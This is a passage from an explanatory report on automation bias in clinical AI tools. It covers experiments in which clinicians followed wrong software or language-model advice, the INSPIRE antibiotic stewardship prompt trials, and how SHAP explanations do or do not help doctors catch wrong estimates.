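In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) examined the log of drug references from the same experiment. They excluded the interrupted scenarios, which left six scenarios per student.

Students tended to check drugs that the software flagged and overlook those it did not. Without software support, they opened the reference for the unsafe drug in 47.1% of scenarios. When the support was wrong and gave no alert for that drug, they opened it in only 15.4%. The researchers varied which patients came with which kind of support, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the drop. When the software gave a false alert for a safe drug, students opened that drug's reference 48.9% of the time.

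Students who opened the relevant reference page made fewer errors. Of those who didn't open the page for the falsely flagged drug, 82.8% left the drug out, compared with 45.9% of those who did. The percentages who missed the unsafe drug when the software was wrong happened to be identical. Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the software reduced checking, because students chose whether to open a page. Those who did may have been more careful in general, and a student who had already decided to leave out a drug had little reason to read about it.

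Almost half of the students who opened a page contradicting the false alert still followed the alert, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". This may be partly because they read less closely. Students who followed the false alert had spent about 24% of their time on the references, compared with about 30% for those who did not. In a separate analysis of the experiment, students who missed the unsafe drug had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. This suggests that they had put in less effort, and makes it unlikely that the task overwhelmed them.

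A hospital that measured verification from its own logs would face the same problem. It could count how often doctors opened the list of earlier cultures before ordering ceftriaxone, but some of those doctors would have scrolled past the resistant result.

### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

In two recent experiments outside prescribing, specialists and qualified doctors also followed wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI estimate was highly accurate for about half of the images and often far from correct for the rest.

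The AI made the participants more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, participants crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. They went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38.

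The estimates improved overall, but switches across the cut-off did slightly more harm than good. The choice between ceftriaxone and meropenem also depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls, so a tool could improve doctors' estimates of resistance and still lead some of them to the wrong drug.

The 38 harmful switches amount to about 7% of judgements, within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found in earlier studies. This rate can't be compared directly with the 64% of false alerts that Lyell's students followed, because the two percentages have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 judgements made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. Lyell and colleagues counted only scenarios with a false alert. If the participants had initially been right and the AI wrong in, say, 100 of the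 560 judgements, they would have switched to a wrong answer in 38% of those cases.

Some of the 38 switches may not have been caused by the AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any help, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

Advice can also influence people who don't adopt it, through anchoring, the tendency for a number to pull a person's estimate towards it even when the number deserves little weight. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a version of the weight-of-advice measure that always falls between 0 and 1. That version ignores the direction of the change, so any drift between the two rounds looks like reliance. In their statistical model, which avoids this problem, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the participant's own earlier estimate. The AI's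 estimate still influenced participants when it was worse than their own, but less strongly.

Something similar could happen even to a doctor who reads the letter from the other hospital. Suppose she would have put the woman's risk at 40% but gives the tool's 4% a weight of 0.44. Her estimate falls to about 24%, barely above the 20% threshold for a stable patient, even though she did all the required checks.

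The second experiment tested written advice from a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial among physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

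Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

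These averages include the three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases where the researchers inserted them, the gap in correct diagnoses for those cases was about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

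The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the physicians would have made on their own. Those who saw wrong advice did worse than those who saw correct advice, but part of that difference may be the loss of good help. Lyell and colleagues could separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice because their students also worked without support. In a later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, those who also saw ratings of the advice's accuracy scored higher than those who saw the advice alone.

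### Experience and time pressure

More experienced pathology professionals relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues divided participants into four bands, from less than 5 years of experience to more than 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. Only two of the 28 participants were in the bottom band, so the estimate for beginners is uncertain. Experienced specialists may also discount good advice as well as bad, so lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement.

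Participants who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt sure of their answers with the AI on the screen relied on it more. A doctor may therefore be confident because she trusts her own reading of the case or because the software has reassured her.

The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to wrong advice after training. Because all of them had taken the same course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

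Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only 10 seconds per image for half of the images. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. Participants made 19 harmful switches out of 280 in both conditions. In those cases, their final estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, that difference could easily be chance.

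Relying more on software when rushed may be sensible. The participants' unaided estimates were worse under the time limit, and they did better with the AI in 10 seconds than alone with no limit. But a countdown poorly reproduces the time pressure in an emergency department, where other patients interrupt a doctor unpredictably. Lyell's students had no time limit, and both groups of physicians in Pakistan had the same 75 minutes, so neither experiment tested the effect of time pressure.

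### How much of this applies to antibiotics

A student who doubted an alert could check it by looking up one drug in the reference, which contained enough information to identify every planted error. A doctor who doubts a 4% probability of resistance has no comparable reference. The culture result will not arrive for days, and it will show only whether this infection was resistant, not whether 4% was a reasonable estimate.

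A clinician can check whether the estimate leaves out something important. In the earlier example of 600 patients with a 4% risk, reading the 12 letters from other hospitals would reveal 6 of the 24 resistant infections. The other 18 patients with resistant infections would receive ceftriaxone however careful their doctors were.

Checking is therefore useful less often than in the simulation, where every scenario contained an error. Only 1 in 50 of these low-risk patients has a letter, so a conscientious doctor could ask dozens of them about other hospitals and learn nothing, and might reasonably start asking less often. If doctors read the letters as rarely as the students opened the reference when no alert appeared, they would find about one of the six detectable infections. Doctors may well do better than students, but they would also have more distractions.

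The finding about missing alerts probably applies best to antibiotic choice. A tool that warns only about high-risk patients would show nothing for the woman with the letter, just as the simulated system showed nothing for the unsafe drug. If the tool displayed 4% instead, the doctor would have an estimate to check, though it might also reassure her.

Clinicians followed false alerts at a high rate, but they may be less likely to follow false reassurance. Leaving out a flagged drug looks cautious, and the harm from missing a necessary treatment is harder to see. Similarly, a doctor who sees a false warning of resistance can order meropenem and feel she has chosen the safe option. If a tool wrongly recommends ceftriaxone, following the advice means accepting a visible risk to her own patient, so she has more reason to look for a problem. None of the experiments tested this difference in antibiotic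 prescribing.

An experiment could test whether clinicians check wrong advice by putting a contrary fact in the patient's file, such as a resistant culture from another hospital, and telling clinicians which records the model had used. Some clinicians would see a low probability, some a high one and some none. Researchers could then record who opened the file, how each person's estimate changed and which drug they ordered. Bolton and colleagues came closest to such a test by including wrong advice in some of their vignettes, but their study was too small to settle the question.

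### What a prescriber can check instead

Since a doctor can't confirm the probability, she has to look for facts that would change it, or change how much risk is acceptable.

| What to check | Where to find it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cultures | Hospital record, discharge letters, the laboratory at another hospital | The probability of resistance, often sharply |
| Recent antibiotics | The patient, relatives, general practice or pharmacy | The probability of resistance |
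| Travel and care elsewhere | The patient or relatives | The probability of resistance |
| Severity | Blood pressure, breathing, alertness, blood tests | The acceptable risk |
| Source of infection | Symptoms, examination, scans | The likely bacteria and the suitable drugs |

Severity is a sensible place to start because it determines how much the other answers matter. If the woman is in septic shock, searching for old letters should not delay the first dose of meropenem, though the letter would still be important if it showed resistance to meropenem.

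For a stable patient, earlier cultures usually deserve the most attention, because recent resistance to the same drug tends to be the strongest predictor. The doctor should check the date and the drug as well as the name of the microbe. If the tool gives an unexpectedly high probability, she can open the culture result behind it and confirm that it belongs to this patient.

Clinicians need to ask specific questions about antibiotics, because a patient who says she takes none may have finished a course three weeks ago, and a prescription from outside the hospital may not appear in its records. Travel matters because resistant bacteria are more common in some countries, and a traveller can carry them home in the gut without symptoms. A stay in a foreign hospital is more concerning than a holiday.

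Clinicians often have to guess how much to adjust the probability for a fact the model did not have, but a rough calculation shows when the adjustment could matter. Suppose a recent trip doubles the odds of resistance. A patient's risk would rise from 4% to just under 8%, still well below a 20% threshold, but a risk of 12% would rise to about 21% and cross it. The letter in the woman's handbag raises her risk from 4% to about 40%, a 16-fold increase in the odds. Checking for minor risk factors is therefore most useful in patients near the threshold, while an earlier resistant culture can change the treatment of someone far below it.

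A probability from a model trained mostly on urine cultures may not apply if the patient's fever turns out to come from the lungs or gallbladder. The source of the infection also rules out some drugs, such as nitrofurantoin for a kidney infection.

Some patients can't answer questions, such as an elderly man who arrives confused and alone, with no records at the hospital. The doctor can't get his medical history that night, but she can treat a low estimate as weak evidence and call his general practice or nursing home in the morning. She can also take cultures before the first dose, because antibiotics may stop the bacteria from growing in the laboratory and leave her without a result she could use to correct the treatment.

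## What prescribers do with risk prompts in hospitals

Doctors in the four randomised INSPIRE trials overrode most prompts that suggested a narrower antibiotic, but still prescribed far fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics. The trials took place at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States, and covered about 580,000 patients admitted with pneumonia or an infection of the urinary tract, skin or abdomen.

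*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which ran at 59 hospitals alongside a matching trial for urinary infections. The team then tested prompts at 92 hospitals and published the results in 2025 as *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection*. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026), Gohil, Avery and colleagues looked separately at the patients with cancer in all four trials.

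### From the order to the prompt

The INSPIRE software gives advice only when a doctor orders an extended-spectrum antibiotic. Suppose the 71-year-old woman is at one of these hospitals and her doctor orders meropenem.

1. The doctor enters the order and chooses a reason for it, such as urinary infection. The ordering system requires a reason for every antibiotic.
2. The software checks that the patient is in the emergency department or on an ordinary ward, and that no more than 72 hours have passed since admission.
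3. It estimates her risk of infection with the bacteria that the ordered drug is meant to cover. For meropenem, these are resistant *Pseudomonas* and gut bacteria whose enzymes destroy drugs like ceftriaxone. For vancomycin, the target is methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a common cause of resistant skin infections.
4. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard-spectrum antibiotic. One click replaces the order, for example with ceftriaxone for pneumonia or cefazolin for a skin infection. The doctor can also override the prompt for any reason and keep the original drug.
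5. If the risk is 10% or higher, no prompt appears and the order goes through.

Unlike the boosted models described earlier, INSPIRE used a single decision tree for each combination of bacterium and type of infection. The tree sorts patients into groups, and a new patient's estimated risk is the share of past patients in the same group who had the bacterium. The researchers used the records of 927,008 patients and considered more than 60 variables, but the resulting rules could be very simple. In the abdominal trial, the models indicated early treatment for MRSA or *Pseudomonas* only for patients who had previously had those bacteria and had undergone abdominal surgery in the past year, which a doctor could check with two questions.

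She would have to ask the patient as well as read the record, because the pneumonia models used only data from HCA's own hospitals. If the other models had the same limit, the woman with the letter would appear to be low risk. A prompt would suggest a narrower drug, and her doctor would be right to override it. In the abdominal trial, clinicians learned during training that the prompts relied on the hospital's electronic record and that they should also consider information from elsewhere.

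The prompt can only correct orders that are too broad. If the doctor had ordered ceftriaxone for a patient whose estimated risk was 40% based on her record, no message would have appeared, and the doctor might have taken its absence as approval.

An expert panel recommended the 10% threshold, which implies that an ineffective drug is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary course of broad-spectrum antibiotics. The researchers suggest that a higher threshold might have been just as safe and more effective. A higher threshold could not have added many prompts in the abdominal trial, because the models already estimated a risk below 10% for more than 98% of patients. It could have added more in the skin trial, where about 76% of patients were below the threshold for MRSA.

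### The four trials

The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals either to receive the prompts or to continue with routine stewardship. If they had randomized individual patients instead, doctors who learned something from one patient's prompt would have applied it to patients without prompts. The hospitals with prompts also received extra training and feedback on their prescribing.

The main measure was days of extended-spectrum therapy during the first three days in hospital. Each drug counts once per day, so two extended-spectrum antibiotics given for three days make six days of therapy. The researchers compared the two sets of hospitals on their change from the baseline period.

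| Infection | Hospitals randomised | Reduction in extended-spectrum use, all patients | Reduction, patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | 28% | 27% |
| Urinary tract | 59 | 17% | 24% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 28% | 17% |
| Abdominal | 92 | 35% | 24% |

In the skin trial, antibiotic use fell from 496.2 to 359.1 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days in hospitals with prompts, and from 511.5 to 488.7 in the other hospitals. These figures give a reduction of about 24% relative to the other hospitals. The published figure of 28% (95% confidence interval 21% to 33%) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between hospitals and for patients admitted more than once.

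That figure leaves out vancomycin, the drug doctors most often use against MRSA. About 73% of patients with skin infections in the hospitals that later got prompts received it during the baseline period. Its use fell by about 10% relative to the other hospitals, in an analysis the researchers added after planning the trial. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since more patients were above the threshold for MRSA and their doctors would not have seen a prompt.

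The reductions appeared by the third month of the phase-in period and lasted until the trials ended. In the pneumonia trial, they continued through the first four months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital staff had little time for stewardship campaigns.

### Most of the change came before the prompt

Doctors rarely took the suggestion in a prompt. The first two rows of the next table show how often they switched. The last two compare those switches with the overall fall in the number of patients who received any extended-spectrum drug.

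| | Pneumonia | Skin | Abdominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose order triggered a prompt | 4,718 | 6,886 | 10,256 |
| Orders switched to a standard-spectrum drug | 591 (12.5%) | 657 (9.5%) | 1,255 (12.2%) |
| Estimated fall in patients given an extended-spectrum drug | 2,400 | 3,300 | 6,400 |
| Switches as a share of that fall | 25% | 20% | 20% |

The estimates in the third row are calculated from the published percentages. In the skin trial, the share of patients given any extended-spectrum drug fell from 55.4% to 43.0% in the hospitals with prompts and from 57.0% to 56.0% in the others. If the share in the hospitals with prompts had also fallen by only one percentage point, it would have ended at 54.4%. The actual share was 11.4 points lower, a difference of about 3,300 of the 29,388 patients. Doctors switched drugs after a prompt for only 657 patients, about 20% of that difference.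 The true share may be lower, because some of the 657 were probably switched from vancomycin, which the 3,300 figure leaves out.

Most of the reduction therefore came from doctors who initially ordered a standard-spectrum drug. In the pneumonia trial, which has the clearest figures on this, doctors first chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of patients in hospitals with prompts (5,937 of 22,782) and 35.5% in hospitals without them (7,807 of 21,998).

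The corresponding figures in the other two papers contain apparent errors. For the skin trial, Gohil and colleagues report that 31.4% of patients started on an extended-spectrum drug in the hospitals with prompts and 40.9% in the others, but the count printed beside the first percentage, 4,832 of 29,388, is 16.4%. The percentage is more likely to be right than the count. In both groups of the pneumonia trial, the number of patients who started on an extended-spectrum drug was about 70% of the number who received one at any time in the first three days. In the skin trial's comparison hospitals, it was 73%. For the hospitals with prompts, 31.4% would also give 73%, while 16.4% would give only 38%.

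The abdominal paper reports the same figures (37.6% and 50.5%) for patients whose first order was an extended-spectrum drug and for patients who received one at any time in the first three days. It is unlikely that both sets are correct, because some patients start on a narrow drug and move to a broader one. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size at the first order is uncertain in that trial.

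Many patients also received a broad drug without their doctor seeing a prompt. In the abdominal trial, 19,010 patients in the hospitals with prompts received a broad drug, but only 10,256 orders triggered a prompt, even though the models rated nearly everyone as low risk. Much of this gap probably arose because doctors often did not enter "abdominal infection" as the reason for the order. They chose it for only 54.4% of the patients who left hospital with that diagnosis, perhaps because the source of the illness was still unclear when they wrote the order.

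### Does a 90% override rate show independent judgement?

An acceptance rate does not show whether doctors checked a suggestion before responding to it, as in the earlier example of two clinicians with the same rate. Doctors who reject nine suggestions in ten are not deferring blindly to a computer, but they can click "override" as automatically as "accept", and neither click records whether they looked at the patient's earlier cultures.

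The override rate also depends on who still sees the prompt. Suppose that in the first month, doctors at one hospital order meropenem for 100 low-risk patients and accept the prompt's suggestion of ceftriaxone for 30 of them. By the sixth month, those doctors have learned to order ceftriaxone from the start. The prompt now appears for only 70 patients, and doctors override it every time. Acceptance has fallen from 30% to zero, but 70 patients still get meropenem, the same number as in the first month. If something similar happened in the INSPIRE trials, the doctors who saw the prompt were mainly those whom training had not persuaded or those who had a specific reason to want the broader drug.

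If doctors overrode prompts because they had information that the model lacked, resistant bacteria should have been more common in their patients than in patients whose doctors switched drugs. The published culture results combine the two groups, so they cannot test this directly, but they do limit how many overrides could have been for patients with resistant bacteria. During the abdominal trial's intervention period, 966 patients in the hospitals with prompts had cultures that grew a bacterium requiring an extended-spectrum drug. Doctors kept the broad drug after about 9,000 prompts. Even if all 966 patients had been among those 9,000, about nine in ten overrides would have been for patients whose cultures grew no such bacterium.

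This looks like large-scale under-reliance, though some doctors may have believed the estimate but been willing to accept less risk than the expert panel. Cultures can also miss the bacterium responsible, particularly in the abdomen, where doctors often can't sample the site of infection. Doctors outside INSPIRE have also been reluctant to reduce treatment. The Stanford doctors mentioned earlier rejected most alerts about switching to tablets.

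The doctors who changed their first orders are harder to classify. They had probably learned, correctly, that resistant infections are rare among their patients. In the pneumonia trial, fewer than 4% of patients with cultures grew a bacterium that required an extended-spectrum drug. But a doctor who orders ceftriaxone out of a new habit never triggers the calculation, so the software does not protect the occasional patient whose record shows a high risk. She may have become better at judging the average patient but less inclined to look for exceptions. The fall in prescribing does not show whether she still checked for earlier resistant cultures.

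### Training, feedback and ways around the prompt

The trials cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the other support that hospitals received. All hospitals received educational material and coaching calls, quarterly in the comparison group and monthly in the group with prompts. Hospitals with prompts also had webinars, visits from the investigators, and lessons on how the software calculated risk and how common resistant bacteria were locally. Their stewardship teams received reports on individual doctors' prescribing. A doctor who knows that colleagues can see how often she orders meropenem may order less of it even without a prompt.

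Prescribing began to fall during the phase-in period, when the investigators also visited the hospitals, so either the prompt or the education could explain the timing. This weakens the case made by Gohil and colleagues for the prompt. They argue that it probably played a prominent part, because prescribing changed quickly and education usually takes longer to work. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give some hospitals only the prompt, some only the training and feedback, some both and some neither.

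The prompt may also have worked by reassuring doctors. The software stored each patient's estimated risk in the medical record, and the researchers suggest that this eased worries about being sued if a culture later grew a resistant bacterium. A reassured doctor might choose the narrower drug without thinking any harder about whether the estimate was right.

Doctors could avoid the prompt by entering a different reason for the antibiotic, so the researchers identified patients by their discharge diagnosis, which the reason entered with the order could not affect. They then checked how often the diagnosis matched that reason.

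| Patients whose order gave the matching reason | Hospitals with prompts | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Skin | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Abdominal | 54.4% | 52.0% |

Widespread avoidance of the prompt is unlikely. If many doctors had picked another reason to escape it, the first column would be clearly lower than the second, and it is not. Figures for whole groups of hospitals could still hide a few doctors who did this regularly.

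Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss messages unread after seeing too many, may also explain the high override rate. The researchers raise this concern because hospitals ran two sets of prompts at once, although they add that doctors may also have become more comfortable with a familiar message. Together, the skin and abdominal prompts appeared for about 17,000 patients at 44 hospitals in a year, or roughly one patient per hospital per day. That is too few to cause fatigue on their own, but they arrived among all the other warnings that an ordering system produces. A doctor who has learned to click past warnings about drug interactions may treat a resistance estimate the same way.

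### Patients with cancer

Cancer and its treatment can weaken the immune system, so doctors have more reason to fear that the first drug won't work. The INSPIRE trials included 36,861 patients with cancer. Before the prompts, between 54.7% and 73.3% of them received an extended-spectrum antibiotic, depending on the type of infection and the group of hospitals. Gohil and colleagues found that the prompts, training and feedback reduced this use by 17% to 27%, close to the reduction in patients generally.

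A "low risk" label was more informative for some infections than for others. Among cancer patients with urinary infections, the models rated more than 93.7% as low risk for the resistant bacteria they targeted. Up to 9% of these low-risk patients grew gut bacteria resistant to drugs like ceftriaxone, or a similarly resistant organism. The rate among all cancer patients with urinary cultures was also about 9%, just under the 10% threshold, so the label added almost no information about an individual patient's risk. The models applied the label more selectively for MRSA in skin infections, rating about 55% of cancer patients as low risk. Of those, 2.1% grew MRSA, compared with 7% of all the cancer patients with cultures.

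The researchers had not built the models specifically for people with weakened immune systems. The trials included too few patients with severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, to show whether the prompts changed prescribing for them or were safe. National guidelines recommend giving these patients antibiotics against *Pseudomonas* immediately when they have a fever. A doctor who overrode the prompt for that reason was following good practice, and the trials explicitly allowed it.

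Deaths in hospital were similar in the two groups of cancer patients, but the counts are too small to rule out a difference. Among those with skin infections, 28 of 978 (2.9%) died in hospitals with prompts and 23 of 1,217 (1.9%) in hospitals without them. Chance could easily produce that difference, and in the abdominal trial the death rate was lower in hospitals with prompts. The analysis compared raw frequencies for these outcomes and did not test whether the differences stayed within a set margin.

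### Were the narrower drugs safe?

In the skin trial, about 6% of patients whom the model rated as low risk for MRSA later grew it, compared with 12.5% of all skin patients. About three quarters of patients were in the low-risk group, so roughly a third of the rest must have grown MRSA. The model clearly separated the two groups, but some low-risk patients still grew MRSA, which cefazolin does not work against. Some of these cultures probably reflected colonisation rather than infection, since the researchers counted every positive result regardless of sample quality.

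To look for harm, the researchers compared how long patients stayed in hospital and how soon any of them moved to intensive care. They reported the results as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which an event happens in two groups. For intensive care, a ratio above 1 means that transfers happened at a higher rate with the prompts, after allowing for differences before the trial. The researchers decided in advance to accept a ratio of up to 1.1, or a 10% higher rate, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

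By this standard, the prompts are shown to be no worse than routine care only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin of 1.1. In the skin trial, the ratio was 1.14 (90% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.31), so the data are compatible with anything from no increase to a 31% increase. The skin paper correctly reports "no evidence of inferiority", because the interval does not lie entirely above the margin either. But the result is inconclusive and does not show that the prompts were safe, and the best estimate is above the margin.

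For length of stay, the event is going home, so a ratio below 1 means slower recovery or discharge. The whole interval must lie above the margin of 0.98.

| | Intensive care transfer (90% interval) | Entirely below 1.1? | Discharge from hospital (90% interval) | Entirely above 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.31) | No | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04) | No |
| Abdominal | 1.10 (0.99 to 1.23) | No | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.06) | Yes |

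The skin trial did not show non-inferiority on either outcome. The abdominal trial showed it for length of stay, although the text of the results section gives a slightly different interval, 0.98 to 1.08, which just touches the margin. Gohil and colleagues call the abdominal result for intensive care "indeterminate". The same description fits the skin result, which the team published on the same day using the same margin.

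Other figures from the skin trial are more reassuring. In both groups of hospitals, 3.0% of patients moved to intensive care during the trial. The ratio was 1.14 because the transfer rate had fallen since the baseline period by about 16% in the comparison hospitals and only 4% in those with prompts. If the true ratio were as high as 1.31, the prompts and training would account for about 7 extra transfers per 1,000 patients. The average stay was 6.4 days with prompts and 6.5 without.

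The pneumonia trial tested for differences instead of setting such a margin. It found no significant difference in intensive care transfers (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21) or length of stay (0.96, 0.91 to 1.01). Both intervals are too wide to meet the margins of the later trials. The researchers also tracked how soon doctors had to switch patients from a standard-spectrum drug to a broader one. If the narrower drugs had often failed, more patients should have been switched in hospitals with prompts, but fewer were (10.8% compared with 11.9%). This may be partly because those hospitals had trained their doctors to avoid broad drugs.

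Hospital-wide averages are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm. In the skin trial, about 3,300 patients avoided a broad drug aimed at *Pseudomonas* and similar bacteria. Fewer than 3% of low-risk patients grew one of those bacteria, so perhaps 100 of the 3,300 received a first drug that did not work. If 50 of those 100 had gone to intensive care as a result, the transfer rate among all 29,388 patients would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

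The main analysis also excluded anyone who moved to intensive care within the first two calendar days, when patients on an ineffective drug might deteriorate. A further analysis that included second-day transfers gave nearly the same results. The trials covered only people who were not critically ill, so these findings don't apply to the patient in septic shock from the earlier example.

### Whether the first drug worked

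INSPIRE measured how much broad treatment doctors gave. An older trial, published by Paul and colleagues in 2006, measured whether the first antibiotic was active against the bacterium that later grew, which is closer to what the patient needs. The trial tested TREAT, a program that calculated the likely source of an infection and the likely bacteria, then recommended specific drugs after weighing their benefits against side effects and future resistance. Wards at hospitals in Israel, Germany and Italy either used the program or carried on without it. Among patients whose bacterium the laboratory identified, 73% received an effective first drug on wards with TREAT, compared with 64% on the other wards.

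TREAT could recommend a broader drug than the doctor had planned, while the INSPIRE prompt only suggests a narrower one. A hospital that used INSPIRE alone might reduce unnecessary meropenem use without helping patients whose risk their doctors had underestimated.

Neither TREAT nor INSPIRE measured how doctors responded when the advice was wrong. TREAT compared wards, so its results combine cases where good advice helped with any where bad advice misled doctors. The INSPIRE papers report how often doctors switched antibiotics, but they don't separate out the patients who turned out to have a resistant infection.

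Doctors accepted 2,503 prompts to switch to a narrow drug in the pneumonia, skin and abdominal trials. If resistant bacteria were as common in these patients as in the low-risk groups overall, fewer than 80 of them received a drug that their infection resisted. That is few enough for a reviewer to read every chart and count the cases in which the doctor had overlooked an available warning.

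## Explanations, confidence displays and withheld predictions

A doctor might overlook fewer warnings in a patient's chart if the tool showed the facts behind its estimate. Many developers therefore add an explanation, usually a short list of the factors that raised or lowered the probability. An invented list for the 71-year-old woman with an estimated 4% risk of resistance to ceftriaxone might look like this.

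| Factor in the hospital's record | Contribution (log odds) |
|---|---|
| Starting value for an average patient | −1.99 |
| No earlier resistant culture | −0.70 |
| No antibiotics in the past 90 days | −0.45 |
| No hospital stay in the past year | −0.24 |
| Age 71 | +0.20 |
| Total | −3.18, or 4% |

On a real screen, coloured bars would probably replace the log odds.

### How feature attribution works

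Feature attribution divides a model's estimate among its inputs. A common method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* describes SHAP as running the trained model on different sets of features and calculating each feature's average contribution.

Suppose a model uses only two facts about a patient, an earlier resistant culture and a recent course of antibiotics.

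| Facts given to the model | Log odds | Probability of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 | 12% |
| Resistant culture only | −0.6 | 35% |
| Recent antibiotics only | −1.4 | 20% |
| Both | −0.4 | 40% |

If the software adds the culture first, the culture contributes 1.4 and the antibiotics add 0.2. If it adds the antibiotics first, they contribute 0.6 and the culture adds 1.0. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 1.2 for the culture and 0.4 for the antibiotics. Together they make 1.6, exactly the distance from −2.0 to −0.4. With more facts, the software averages over every possible order:

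*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*f*(earlier facts and *i*) − *f*(earlier facts)].

Here *f* is the model's output in log odds and *φ*ᵢ is the contribution of fact *i*. To leave a fact out, the software typically substitutes values from other patients and averages the results.

The calculation shows how the model got from 12% to 40%, but not whether 40% is right or what made the bacteria resistant. The Oxfordshire models described earlier used the number of recent blood tests as an input. A bar for "many blood tests" would accurately describe such a model even though blood tests do not cause resistance.

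The largest item on the woman's list is "no earlier resistant culture", but she has had one that is missing from this hospital's record. A doctor who has read the letter in her handbag would see the conflict immediately, while one who has not might find the list reassuring.

Clinicians tend to like these lists. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP displays, and many said the factors matched their clinical experience, although one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. *Informing antimicrobial stewardship with explainable AI* (2023), which applied the method to antibiotic choice, found associations that broadly matched specialists' expectations and concluded that such explanations support wider adoption. Matching expectations is a reasonable test of a model as a whole but a poor test of one estimate, because the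 woman's misleading 4% comes from the same sensible associations as everyone else's.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

The argument for explanations is that clinicians can compare a model's reasons with the patient and reject its advice when the reasons don't fit. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted this argument. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the agency's guidance calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

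The best-known test is the US respiratory failure experiment mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing each patient's breathing failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

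| Change from accuracy without AI (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmap improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it could have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. Some of the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, and a coloured patch over a bone is hard to interpret. A written list with "age over 80" at the top would be clearer, but many doctors would find it plausible, since pneumonia is more common in old age.

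In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the factors that most influenced it. The AI recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen by doctors without advice, and the recommendation with the list shifted them by 85 ml an hour.

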